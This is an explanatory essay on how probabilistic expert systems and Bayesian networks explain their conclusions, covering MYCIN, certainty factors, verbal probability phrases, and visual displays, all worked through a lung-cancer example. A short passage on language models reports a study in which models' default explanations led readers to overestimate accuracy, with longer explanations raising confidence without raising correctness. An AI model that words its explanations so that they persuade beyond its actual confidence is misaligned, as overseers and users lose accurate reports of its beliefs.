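# What decades of explaining probabilistic expert systems teach about reporting a model's beliefs

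## What is a probabilistic expert system, and what in it needs explaining?

An expert system is a computer program that stores the knowledge of specialists and applies it to one case at a time, such as a patient or a crime scene. The first ones date from the 1970s and stored this knowledge as rules. A probabilistic expert system stores it as probabilities, usually in a Bayesian network, which is a graph of named variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The user enters what is known about the case, and the program computes the updated probabilities of the other variables.

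A probabilistic expert system outputs a probability, such as a 24% chance of lung cancer. A doctor who has to act on that number will want to know how the system reached it, and since the 1980s researchers have tried to explain this with words, pictures, lists of evidence, chains of reasoning and stories. People who supervise today's neural networks want much the same thing, but their problem is harder to study because nobody named the variables inside such a network and nobody can look up what it should have concluded.

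### MYCIN and its rules

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, gave advice on meningitis and blood infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that its developers had drawn from experts. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*.

During a consultation, MYCIN asked the doctor questions, and the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, the program printed the goal it was pursuing (the category of the organism), the facts it had already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to live with or without oxygen) and the rule it was trying to complete. A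 second WHY printed the next goal up, which was to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to see how the program had established a fact. It cited rule 27 for the point about oxygen, and for the gram stain it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

All this came from two simple devices. A history tree recorded every goal in the consultation and every rule tried for it, and a translator turned the rules into English. Translation was manageable because the developers had written all the rules from a library of 60 building blocks. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group recalled that the feature began as a debugging command and became a major research effort once they saw that doctors, too, would want it. They also admitted that MYCIN could print a rule but had no record of the medical mechanism that made it true, which left students, in particular,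 with little to learn from.

### Why the rules gave way to networks

MYCIN's designers avoided ordinary probability because the practical probabilistic programs of the day assumed that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases and that symptoms were independent of one another given the disease. Both assumptions were often false. MYCIN used certainty factors instead. The expert gave each rule a number between −1 and 1 for how far the rule's condition should raise or lower belief in its conclusion, and simple formulas combined the numbers.

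*The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), an article that dates from the early 1990s, uses a story to show how this goes wrong. Dr Watson, a practical joker, phones Mr Holmes to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is sounding. Mrs Gibbons, who is more reliable, reports the same. Watson's call supports "alarm" with a factor of 0.5, Mrs Gibbons's call with 0.9, and "alarm" supports "burglary" with 0.99. The calculation causes no problem at this stage. The two calls combine to 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and multiplying by 0.99 gives 0.94 for burglary.

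Then the radio reports an earthquake, and earthquakes can set off this alarm. In the rule system the newscast supports "earthquake", which supports "alarm", which supports "burglary", so belief in a burglary goes up. It should go down, because the earthquake accounts for the noise. Heckerman also gave probability tables for the same story. Worked through, they put the probability that the alarm sounded at 17% after the two calls and 73% after the newscast, while the probability of a burglary drops from 0.16% to 0.06%. (The figures for burglary are small because the tables make burglaries rare, one in 10,000. A certainty factor of 0.94 measures a change in belief and says nothing about where belief started.)

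Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary would not fix this, because the rule would also fire when no neighbour had called, and an earthquake then has no bearing on burglary. To get every case right, the expert would have to write a separate rule for each combination of observations. Repeated reports cause a related error. If radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths in a disaster, but rely on one source, certainty factors count that source three times.

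Heckerman traced these failures to the fact that uncertain rules, unlike logical ones, depend on how one learned the premise and what else one knows. For example, "If two lines are parallel, they do not meet" holds however one learned that the lines are parallel and whatever else one knows, but whether "If the alarm sounds, suspect a burglary" holds depends on how one learned of the alarm and what else one knows.

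MYCIN was easy to explain because it treated each rule as holding by itself, and a printed rule works as a reason only if it holds regardless of what else is known. When the force of each piece of knowledge depends on everything else known about the case, no single piece can be quoted as the reason for the conclusion, and an explanation has to show how the pieces interact.

Bayesian networks handle the interactions correctly. By the early 1990s even Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's creators, had come to favor them. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, concludes that networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors. But networks are harder to explain than methods built to imitate human reasoning, according to *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002), because their reasoning is normative, meaning that it follows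 the laws of probability and does not try to reproduce how a person thinks.

In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (2013, first published in 1990), Henrion and Druzdzel asked whether developers had to choose "between the unreliable and the inexplicable". They agreed that probability theory describes human thinking badly. But they found surprisingly little experimental evidence that certainty factors describe it any better, and a system that did copy human reasoning would also copy its known errors. Scott and colleagues had never claimed that MYCIN thought like a doctor, only that it used similar knowledge to reach similar answers. So the main advantage of the rules was that a person could read each step separately.

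### A network small enough to work by hand

The five-variable network in the table below is a standard teaching example. In 2025, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín used it in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* to check whether lay participants understood the basics. Arrows run from smoking and air pollution to lung cancer, and from lung cancer to the X-ray result and breathlessness.

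| Variable | Arrows come from | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | none | 0.30 |
| High pollution | none | 0.10 |
| Lung cancer | smoker, pollution | smoker, high pollution: 0.05; smoker, low: 0.03; non-smoker, high: 0.02; non-smoker, low: 0.001 |
| Positive X-ray | lung cancer | with cancer: 0.90; without: 0.20 |
| Breathlessness | lung cancer | with cancer: 0.65; without: 0.30 |

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones present. No arrow runs from smoking to the X-ray, which amounts to a claim that smoking affects the X-ray only by way of cancer: once one knows whether the patient has cancer, smoking is no further help in predicting the X-ray. Because of such claims, the probability of any complete description of a patient is a product of table entries:

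P(smoker, pollution, cancer, X-ray, breathlessness) = P(smoker) × P(pollution) × P(cancer | smoker, pollution) × P(X-ray | cancer) × P(breathlessness | cancer)

The bar means "given". Five yes-or-no variables have 32 possible combinations, so a full table would need 31 separate numbers, whereas the network needs ten. Working systems are far bigger. bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, a public collection of benchmark networks, lists the cancer example at ten parameters, the medical network HEPAR II at 1,453 and the pathology network PATHFINDER at 72,079.

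The arrows in the example run from cause to effect, and people find such networks easier to build and read. The mathematics does not require arrows to be causal. When software learns a network from data, an arrow may mark only a statistical dependence.

A *finding* is one observed fact entered into the network, such as a positive X-ray, and all the findings together are the *evidence*. The *target* is the variable whose probability the user wants explained, here lung cancer. Its *prior* is its probability before the evidence is entered, and its *posterior* is its probability afterwards.

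To get the prior for cancer, one weights each entry in the cancer table by how common that combination of smoking and pollution is:

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0116

That is about 1.2%. Now suppose the X-ray is positive. Of 100,000 people, 1,163 have cancer, and 1,047 of those have a positive X-ray. Of the 98,837 without cancer, 19,767 also have a positive X-ray. So of the 20,814 people with a positive X-ray, 1,047 have cancer, or 5.0%. The figure is low because cancer is rare, so false alarms far outnumber true ones. This surprises many people, who expect a higher probability from an X-ray that catches 90% of cancers.

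Further findings raise the figure:

| Evidence | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| Positive X-ray | 5.0% |
| Positive X-ray, smoker | 12.9% |
| Positive X-ray, smoker, breathless | 24.4% |

The order in which the user enters the findings changes the intermediate probabilities but not the final one, so a step-by-step explanation of a case depends on the order the explainer chooses.

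### Three directions of inference

Evidence can travel along the arrows or against them. *Predictive* inference runs from cause to effect. Learning that the patient smokes raises the probability of cancer from 1.2% to 3.2%, which in turn raises the probability of a positive X-ray from 20.8% to 22.2%. *Diagnostic* inference runs from effect to cause. A positive X-ray makes cancer more probable and slightly raises the probability that the patient smokes, from 30% to 32%.

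*Intercausal* inference connects two causes of the same effect. Suppose a biopsy shows that a patient has cancer. The probability that the patient smokes is 0.83, since 960 of the 1,163 cancer patients in every 100,000 people are smokers. If we then learn that the patient lives in heavy pollution, the probability of smoking drops to 0.52, since 150 of the 290 cancer patients who live in heavy pollution smoke. The pollution partly accounts for the cancer, which leaves less for smoking to explain. Researchers call it *explaining away* when learning that one cause of an observed effect is present makes another cause less probable.

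No arrow joins smoking and pollution, and if nothing else is known about a patient, learning the pollution level doesn't change the probability that the patient smokes. The two become linked only when there is evidence of their shared effect, and the link is only as strong as that evidence. With a positive X-ray in place of a biopsy, learning that pollution is high lowers the probability of smoking only from 32.06% to 32.00%. The question "does pollution bear on whether this patient smokes?" therefore has three different correct answers, depending on whether the file contains no other evidence, a positive X-ray or a biopsy.

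Henrion and Druzdzel worked out when explaining away occurs for two causes that are initially independent and an effect known to be present. One cause explains away the other exactly when the probability of the effect with both causes present, multiplied by its probability with neither, is less than the product of its probabilities under each cause alone. The cancer network meets this condition, since 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 is far below 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006.

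Finding one cause of an observed effect can also make another cause more likely, which is the opposite of explaining away. Flammable material and a spark together cause fire, but neither does much alone, so a person who sees smoke and then finds flammable material should become more confident that there was a spark. In the 1993 paper *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, Druzdzel (2013) counted both patterns as intercausal and described explaining away as the more common.

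It is not clear how easily ordinary people follow this kind of inference. Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a stranger's house and then notices small paw-prints. Most said without difficulty that the prints should make Harry less inclined to suspect a cold, since a cat and an allergy would account for the sneezing. Yet Babakov and colleagues left intercausal inference out of their introduction for lay participants because they judged that it might be too hard. The two positions are compatible, because people already know that cats can make someone sneeze but have no such causal knowledge to help them with a diagram of unfamiliar variables.

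### What there is to explain

"Explain the network" can mean different things. Lacave and Díez sorted the existing methods into three groups by what they explain.

*Explaining the evidence* means finding the state of the unobserved variables that best accounts for the observations. The usual choice is the *most probable explanation*, which is the most probable assignment of values to all the unobserved variables, given the evidence. For the breathless smoker with the positive X-ray, it is "low pollution, no cancer", with a probability of 68%. Although this is the most probable assignment, a doctor who was given only this explanation would not learn that the probability of cancer is 24%.

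*Explaining the model* means displaying the network's variables, arrows and tables as they stand before anyone enters a case. Teachers use this to teach newcomers about a field, and developers use it to find mistakes. Lacave and Díez cite HEPAR II, which its developers debugged with the explanation tools of a program named Elvira.

*Explaining the reasoning* means showing how the evidence led to the posterior. It includes explaining the result the user sees, why the user did not get an expected result (why is the probability of cancer only 5% after a positive X-ray?), and what would happen in hypothetical cases (what would the probability be if the patient had never smoked?). The explanation can be local, justifying the change in one variable by changes in its neighbours, or it can follow whole lines of reasoning from the findings to the target.

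Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, added *explaining the decision*, in which the user asks whether there is enough evidence to act and, if not, what to find out next. One measure they included is the same-decision probability, the chance that the decision would stay the same if some unknown fact were learned.

In the cancer network, for example, suppose a doctor orders a biopsy once cancer is at least 20% probable. A smoker with a positive X-ray has a 13% probability of cancer, so the doctor does not order one. But the doctor has not yet asked about breathlessness. There is a 35% chance that the patient will report it, which would raise the probability of cancer to 24% and reverse the decision. There is a 65% chance that the patient will not, which would lower it to 7%. The same-decision probability is therefore 65%, and the question is worth asking.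 An explanation of how the network reached 13% would not show that the answer could change the decision.

Most of the literature is about explaining the reasoning, which is also the hardest of the four to explain because it involves interactions such as explaining away. Someone who has to act on a network's output may well have a more urgent need for an explanation of the decision.

### What an overseer wants, and why an exact answer helps

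The MYCIN group listed five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They added that users must understand a conclusion well enough to take responsibility for acting on it, as physicians do both morally and legally. These aims can conflict. An explanation that persuades a user to accept a bad conclusion fails that user, who is responsible for acting on it.

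An *overseer*, a person who must decide whether to rely on a model, correct it or stop it, is in the same position as the physician. The overseer's questions are still easy to state when the model is a *learned model*, a neural network whose internal variables come from training and were never given names. The overseer wants to know what the model's beliefs are, how strong they are, what they are based on, and what would change them. The overseer also wants to know whether there is enough information to act on, and whether the model contains relevant information that it has not reported. Above all, the explanation must be *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the model actually computed, whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

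Anyone can test for that in a Bayesian network. Suppose an explanation gives the X-ray as the main reason for the 24% probability of cancer. Removing the X-ray and recomputing lowers the probability to 6.7%, while removing the smoking instead lowers it only to 10.3%, so the claim is correct. A fluent, reasonable-sounding explanation can still be false as an account of what the network computed. Suppose the doctor reads that the patient probably lives in heavy pollution, which together with the smoking would account for the alarming findings. The network's probability of high pollution for this patient is only 11%, barely above the 10% it started from.

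With a reference answer like this, researchers can measure separately whether an explanation is faithful, whether people understand it and whether it persuades them, and can see how often the three go together. The reference answer is exact about the network but may be wrong about the patient, because the tables come from data or expert judgement, and either can be mistaken. Someone also has to choose and name the variables in advance, so doing well here is an easier test of a method than explaining a learned model would be.

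## How can the strength of a belief be put into words?

A Bayesian network produces a number, but people mostly talk about chances in words. When Henrion and Druzdzel recorded people reasoning aloud about Harry's sneezing, they heard almost no numbers. A program that explains itself in everyday language therefore needs a rule for turning probabilities into phrases. It also needs a rule for describing changes in probability, because much of an explanation is about how far a finding raised or lowered it.

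### Elsaesser's templates

An early set of such rules came from a prototype, designed for the US Environmental Protection Agency, that estimated whether new chemicals cause cancer. *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems* (Elsaesser, 2013, dating from 1987) describes the program. It took a prior probability from the chemical's structure and updated it with laboratory results. It then filled the gaps in a fixed sentence with phrases from two lists.

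The first list has eleven phrases for levels of probability, each covering eight or nine percentage points. "Almost certain" covers 0.91 to 0.99, "fair chance" 0.46 to 0.54 and "highly improbable" 0.01 to 0.08. Elsaesser chose eleven by assuming that short-term memory holds about five items, which allows five phrases on either side of a midpoint. The second list has five phrases for increases in probability, from "a bit more likely" to "a great deal more likely", and five for decreases.

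The program chose from the second list by dividing the posterior by the sum of the posterior and the prior. The result depends only on the ratio of posterior to prior. It is 0.5 when the probability has not changed and 0.83 when it has grown fivefold. Lacave and Díez give the cut-offs as ratios. A probability that has grown at least fivefold is "a great deal more likely", and one that has grown between 2.5 and 5 times is "much more likely". Elsaesser argued for ratios with the example that a rise from 0.91 to 0.95 seems slight while a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 seems large, although both are four percentage points.

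Elsaesser tried the explanations on about 100 technical staff at the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. Each person got seven problems in which people tend to ignore the prior, as many do with the X-ray that catches 90% of cancers. Most of those who worked without explanations made this mistake. The answers of those who had explanations shifted towards the correct range. This is weak evidence of understanding, though, because the explanations end by stating the posterior in words, so participants may have read off the answer.

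### Ratio or difference?

In a paper from the late 1980s, *How much more probable is "much more probable"?*, Elsaesser and Henrion (2013) tested whether people choose phrases by ratio. Each questionnaire listed 40 changes in the probability of an unspecified "Event A", such as a fall from 5% to 1%. For each change, the participant chose among "a little", "somewhat", "quite a bit" and "a great deal" more (or less) likely. Nineteen MITRE staff judged 747 changes in all.

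If people go by ratio, they should switch from "a little" to "somewhat" once the probability has grown by a certain factor, whereas if they go by difference, they should switch once it has risen by a certain number of percentage points. Elsaesser and Henrion also considered a fixed ratio of odds, where the odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen.

The difference between the two probabilities fitted people's choices best. For increases, people switched phrases at rises of roughly 9, 18 and 32 percentage points, almost regardless of the starting point. These boundaries, together with similar ones for decreases, matched 72% of the choices. The exception was the boundary for "a great deal less likely", which took a fall of about 28 points from 40% but about 50 points from 90%.

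The two rules give different results even for Elsaesser's own sample output. In it, the probability that a chemical is a carcinogen rises from "not quite an even chance" (37–45%) before a test to "highly probable" (82–90%) after it, and the program labels this change "somewhat more likely". Under the boundaries from the experiment, any rise between those ranges is "a great deal more likely".

In the lung cancer network the disagreement runs the other way, because cancer is rare:

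| Findings added | Probability of cancer | By ratio | By difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray | 1.2% to 5.0% | much more likely (about 4 times) | a little more likely (about 4 points) |
| Then smoker | 5.0% to 12.9% | much more likely (2.6 times) | a little more likely (8 points) |
| X-ray, smoker and breathless together | 1.2% to 24.4% | a great deal more likely (about 21 times) | quite a bit more likely (23 points) |

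Neither phrase for the X-ray is good enough by itself. "Much more likely" could alarm a patient whose chance of cancer is one in twenty, and a doctor who reads "a little more likely" wouldn't know that the risk has quadrupled. Adding words for the probability before and after the X-ray doesn't solve the problem, because 1.2% and 5.0% are both "highly improbable" on Elsaesser's list. A template filled in by these rules would read roughly: "It is highly improbable that the patient has lung cancer. The positive X-ray makes lung cancer much more likely. It is highly improbable that the patient has lung cancer."

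Ratios also depend on which outcome one names. When the probability of cancer quadruples, the probability of no cancer falls from 98.8% to 95.0%, a ratio close to 1. Differences and odds don't have this defect. The odds of cancer grow by a factor of 4.5, and the odds against it shrink by the same factor. That factor is 0.90 divided by 0.20, because a positive X-ray is 4.5 times as common among people with cancer as among people without it. It measures how strong the X-ray is as evidence, whatever the patient's prior.

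The experiment is also a poor guide to rare events. The researchers drew their pairs at random from between 1% and 99%, so only about six of the 747 would have had both values below 10%. The fitted boundaries give odd results at the low end. A probability has to fall by about six points to become "somewhat less likely", so a drug that cut a risk from 6% to 1% would make the harm only "a little less likely". Event A also had no consequences, and Elsaesser and Henrion expected context to add variation. They recommended that any real system be able to show the numbers behind its phrases.

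Some wording is still based on the difference in probability. The interface in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) describes each finding's effect with phrases such as "moderately increases", chosen by the absolute change in the target's probability. These phrases are easy to follow when probabilities are moderate, but where the important outcomes are rare, such a scale would describe the effects of most useful findings as small.

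### Sentences that include the number

Druzdzel's solution was to print the phrase and the number together. QIQ, a program Henrion and Druzdzel built, printed sentences such as "Cold is very unlikely (p=0.08)" and, for comparisons, "Cold is slightly less likely than cat (0.08/0.10)". Readers could use whichever they preferred and might in time learn what probabilities the phrases stood for.

For the arrows, QIQ used words of frequency, as in "Cat commonly (p=0.8) causes allergy." The number is a *causal strength*, the probability that a cat, if present, is enough to cause the allergy. When an effect has several possible causes, this differs from the probability of the effect given the cause. In the sneezing network, a cat and a dog each produce paw marks with strength 0.5, and unlisted causes produce them with probability 0.1. If there is a cat and no dog, paw marks are absent only when both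 the cat and the unlisted causes fail to produce them, so the probability of paw marks is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. If there is also a dog, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.775.

This arithmetic assumes that each cause works or fails independently of the others. QIQ also had a pattern for stating this assumption, as in "Cold does not affect the tendency of allergy to cause sneezing". Other patterns indicated whether the list of causes was complete, as in "Cat is the only cause of allergy."

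Sentences about independence are easy to get wrong. Lacave and Díez, describing Druzdzel's method, give the example "Given sneezing, cold and allergy are independent." This is backwards because learning of the sneezing makes the two dependent, through explaining away. A correct sentence of this form, from the cancer network, is "Given lung cancer, smoking and the X-ray result are independent."

QIQ also let users choose between several mappings from numbers to phrases, or set a separate mapping for each event, since "unlikely" may mean one probability for an allergy to an antibiotic and another for death during an operation. In the sample output, a probability of 0.1 is "unlikely" for a cat and "very unlikely" for the unlisted causes of paw marks, so a reader who saw only the words would think the probabilities were different.

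### How much readers differ

People use many different phrases for probabilities when they choose their own words. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which 20 people came up with 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities shown on a wheel of chance. It also reports that readers tend to interpret a phrase as a probability closer to 50% than the writer intended.

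Even professional training does not fix a word's meaning. In the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts, "chance" could mean only 30%, 40% or 50%. But when researchers gave weather forecasters the same word in medical sentences, they read it as 39% on average for a sprained ankle and 18% for a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot, evidently because they allowed for how common each event is. This is a particular problem for a Bayesian network, because its posterior already includes the prior. A reader who interprets "a chance of cancer" as a lower probability because cancer is rare counts that rarity twice.

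However, Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that the average reading of most of them varied only modestly from study to study. "Possible" was an exception. Individual readers can still differ when the averages agree, which matters because an explanation usually has one reader at a time.

Translation adds variation. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) compared English with French, German, Mandarin and Arabic by asking people to draw the proportion each phrase suggested. Only five expressions, among them "almost certain", showed no significant difference between languages. People drew lower proportions for the counterparts of "likely" and "probable" than for the English words, in some cases below 50%.

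### Official scales, and numbers in brackets

Some organisations have tried to fix the meanings of these phrases by issuing a scale. In the US intelligence community's standard, "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "very unlikely" 5–20%. In the same standard, "highly improbable" is a synonym for "very unlikely", although its upper limit on Elsaesser's list is 8%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for anything above 90%.

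Readers seldom consult these scales. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier experiment on climate reports in which people clicked through to the table of definitions about one time in eight. According to Fordham University, most participants in an international study took the panel's "very likely" to mean around 70%.

Wintle and colleagues tested several remedies on 924 members of the public. Participants read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing a phrase such as "unlikely", and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the authors meant. One group saw only the words, a second could click to open the official table, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence. The overlap between the readers' ranges and the official ones averaged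 32% with words alone and 66% with brackets. The table and the hover text made little difference.

These percentages depend on how one scores agreement. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is within the official 55–80%, but scores only 60% because the measure penalises a range for being narrower than the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021) rescored the data without that penalty in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* and got 51% for words alone, about 60% for the table and the hover text, and 82% for brackets. So words work better than the first analysis suggested, but brackets still score much higher. It is perhaps more surprising that brackets did not score close to 100%, since these readers had the answer in front of them. Some may have doubted that the writers were following their own scale.

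### The case for words and the case for numbers

People find words more natural than numbers, and words let them express an opinion without claiming more precision than they have. This matters most when experts are supplying a network's probabilities. *Talking probabilities* (Renooij and Witteman, 1999) presents a scale developed for this task, with numbers on one side and seven Dutch phrases on the other, from "impossible" to "certain". Renooij and Witteman report that cancer specialists who had struggled to give numbers alone worked much better with the double scale.

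They also checked whether words and numbers lead to the same decisions. About 110 people made choices such as whether to prescribe a drug to a patient who might be allergic to it, with the probability given as either a phrase or a number. The choices were much the same either way. The main exception was "uncertain", which the scale puts at 25% and which some people seem to have read as 50% or as anything short of certainty. The result supports using a short, carefully chosen list of phrases, but not letting people choose their own words. Even careful lists conflict. For example, "probable" is 85% on this scale and 55–80% on the American one.

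People like to receive probabilities as numbers. In a survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 65% preferred to express their own uncertainty in words, but 70% preferred to get other people's in numbers. Numbers can also be ambiguous. Renooij and Witteman mention that some patients who were told they had a 35% chance of disease were more alarmed than the doctor intended, while others were falsely reassured because the chance was below 50%.

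The case for numbers is stronger when reporting what a network computed. Vague words suit someone whose opinion is vague, but the network's posterior is exact. If the tables behind it are rough guesses, "about 24%" or a range expresses that better than "rather unlikely" does. Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter (2020), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language*, complain that developers commonly print bare numbers and overlook the research on phrasing. They are right if they mean that words should be added, but the bracket experiments give no reason to remove the numbers. Printing both exposes any mismatch, and lay readers have complained when the words and numbers seemed to disagree. For the X-ray, a serviceable sentence would be: "The positive X-ray raises the probability of lung cancer from 1.2% to 5.0%, about four times as high but still only one in twenty."

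### When a language model chooses the words

All these programs use a fixed table to turn the number into a phrase, so anyone can look up what "improbable" stands for. A language model instead composes its own wording. It also assigns probabilities to its possible answers internally, but nothing guarantees that "I'm fairly sure" corresponds to any one of those probabilities.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence people had after reading the answers and explanations. With the models' default explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people gave estimates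 closer to it and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that would not remove the effect of length, because it comes from how readers judge explanations.

Rewording of this kind requires knowing what the phrases mean to people and to the model. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which compares language models with people, pools earlier studies into a table of human readings. The table lists "very probable" at 87%, "probable" at 68% and "quite probable" at 60%, so adding "quite" appears to weaken the word. That may reflect real usage, or it may come from averaging studies that used different methods. If a researcher uses such a table to convert a model's phrases into numbers, any error from the averaging will affect those numbers too.

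*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests models on eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", that match those in Mosteller and Youtz's work. Each model gives a number from 0 to 100 for each expression, first without an explanation and then with one. A further test checks whether the mapping is consistent in both directions. A model that translates "likely" as 70% but 70% as "very likely" would fail. However, a model could pass and still use "very likely" for an answer to which it internally assigns even odds, because the test covers the meanings the model assigns to the words, not how it uses them to report its own beliefs. The same doubt applies to a model that describes another network's activations, the numbers that network computes internally, in ordinary language.

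## What can a picture of the network show?

A sentence usually describes one probability, but a single finding can change the probabilities of most variables in a Bayesian network. A picture can show all these changes at once. The network is already drawn as nodes, which stand for the variables, joined by arrows, so most software explains it by adding bars, colours, thicker lines or movement to that drawing.

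### Bars on the nodes

With nothing added, the graph shows only which variables depend directly on which others. It doesn't show how strong the influences are, and it looks the same for every patient.

HUGIN, Netica, GeNIe and Elvira, all programs for building and running networks, can add a bar to the picture for each value of a variable. The bar's length shows the current probability of that value and changes when the user enters a finding. A positive X-ray lengthens the bar for cancer from 1.2% to 5.0%, for smoking from 30% to 32%, for breathlessness from 30.4% to 31.8% and for high pollution from 10% to 10.6%.

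Bars, like phrases chosen by the difference between two probabilities, make it easy to miss a large relative change in a small probability. If a full bar is 100 pixels long, the X-ray lengthens the cancer bar only from one pixel to five, although the risk has quadrupled.

A display of final probabilities also leaves out the steps that led to them. Champion and Elkan (2017) make this complaint about the output of inference programs in general in *Visualizing the Consequences of Evidence in Bayesian Networks*. For the breathless smoker with the positive X-ray, the screen shows three findings at 100% and cancer at 24.4%. It doesn't show that the probability of cancer was 5.0% after the X-ray was entered and 12.9% after smoking was added.

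Elvira partly solves this by keeping several cases on the screen, as Luque and Díez describe in *Decision analysis with influence diagrams using Elvira’s explanation facilities*. The first case has no evidence, and the user adds others with whatever findings are of interest. Each variable has one bar per case, with numbers for the current case only. Elvira can also colour each node by whether its probability is higher or lower than in the previous case, or in a case the user has picked. For the cancer network, a user could set up cases with no X-ray, a positive X-ray and a negative X-ray, and compare the probabilities of 1.2%, 5.0% and 0.15%.

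Luque and Díez needed this kind of comparison while building a medical model that included decisions as well as probabilities. Their expert wondered why the model recommended against a certain test. They could not simply enter a positive result, because the model's policy was not to test. After they changed Elvira to let users override the policy, they saw that even a positive result would leave the disease too improbable to treat, so the test could not change the decision.

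Champion and Elkan draw each node as a pie chart of the variable's probabilities under one set of evidence, with a ring around it for a second set. Each colour stands for one value of the variable, but they had only six colours, and some variables had more than 15 values.

### Colours for the sign of an influence

Elvira can also colour the arrows, to answer the question "does more of this make that more probable?" Lacave and Díez give the exact rule. Take an arrow from A to C, and let b be any combination of values of the other variables with arrows into C. If A and C are yes-or-no variables, the link is *positive* when

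P(C | A, b) > P(C | not A, b) for every b.

The link is *negative* when the inequality is reversed for every b, and *null* when the two sides are equal for every b. Otherwise its sign is unknown. For variables with more than two ordered values, such as mild, moderate and severe, a link is positive when higher values of A lead to higher values of C for every b. Elvira draws positive links in red, negative ones in blue and undefined ones in purple.

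All four links in the cancer network are red, which marks a positive influence. Smoking raises the probability of cancer from 0.02 to 0.05 when pollution is high and from 0.001 to 0.03 when it is low. Lacave and Díez remark that most links in causal networks are positive, so the exceptions deserve a look. Luque and Díez found the colours very useful for catching numbers that contradicted what their experts had said about the direction of an influence.

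Suppose a developer types 0.005 instead of 0.05 for smokers in high pollution. Both links turn purple because smoking now appears to protect people in polluted areas and harm everyone else, while pollution appears to protect smokers and harm non-smokers. But if the developer types 0.5, both links stay red, because the error doesn't reverse either effect. A link can also be purple when there is no mistake. In one of Luque and Díez's diagrams, the link from treatment to quality of life is purple because the treatment helps patients who have the disease and harms those who do not.

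The colours also don't show how causes interact. The table below compares the original cancer network with an altered version in which smoking and pollution do little harm separately but a lot together.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk with neither cause | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Smoking only | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| High pollution only | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability that a cancer patient smokes | 83% | 73% |
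| The same, once we learn that pollution is high | 52% | 91% |

The two networks have the same arrows and the same four red links, but pollution explains away the smoking in the original and makes it more probable in the altered version. The difference comes entirely from the numbers in the cancer table, which neither the graph nor the colours show.

One could draw the table instead. Chiang and colleagues attached a small heat map to each arrow, a grid in which the shade of each cell stands for a probability. It shows what a variable's table looks like and can make an odd entry noticeable. But Champion and Elkan point out that it seems to work only when a variable has a single arrow coming in. The X-ray table fits on its arrow as a two-by-two grid, but the cancer table has no obvious place because it belongs to two arrows jointly. Shading would not help much with the cancer table either,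 since 0.001 and 0.05 look almost the same on a scale from 0 to 1, although one risk is fifty times the other.

Most programs show the numbers in a separate window, which takes the reader away from the graph. Cossalter, Mengshoel and Selker (2011), in *Visualizing and Understanding Large-Scale Bayesian Networks*, considered this an important weakness of existing tools, especially for large networks. In their design, lines connect each floating table to its node, and another view shows the differences between two tables that should be similar.

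### Thickness, and the flow of evidence

Some programs, such as GeNIe, draw thicker arrows for stronger influences. Which influence counts as stronger depends on the measure, as it did with phrases. Smoking raises the probability of cancer from 0.3% to 3.2%, which is 11 times as high but only 3 percentage points more. Cancer raises the probability of a positive X-ray from 20% to 90%, which is 4.5 times as high and 70 points more. The X-ray arrow should therefore be about 24 times as thick as the smoking arrow if thickness represents the difference, but thinner than the smoking arrow if it represents the ratio.

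When two variables are connected in more than one way, the designer must also choose which influence an arrow's thickness shows. *Link Strength in Bayesian Networks* (Boerlage, 1994) defines the *connection strength* from A to B as the most that belief in B can change when one learns whether A is true. *Link strength* is an upper bound on the part of this that is due to the direct link alone. If the cancer network had an extra arrow from smoking to breathlessness, smoking would affect breathlessness both directly and through cancer. The new arrow's thickness should reflect only the direct part, or the reader will count the route through cancer twice.

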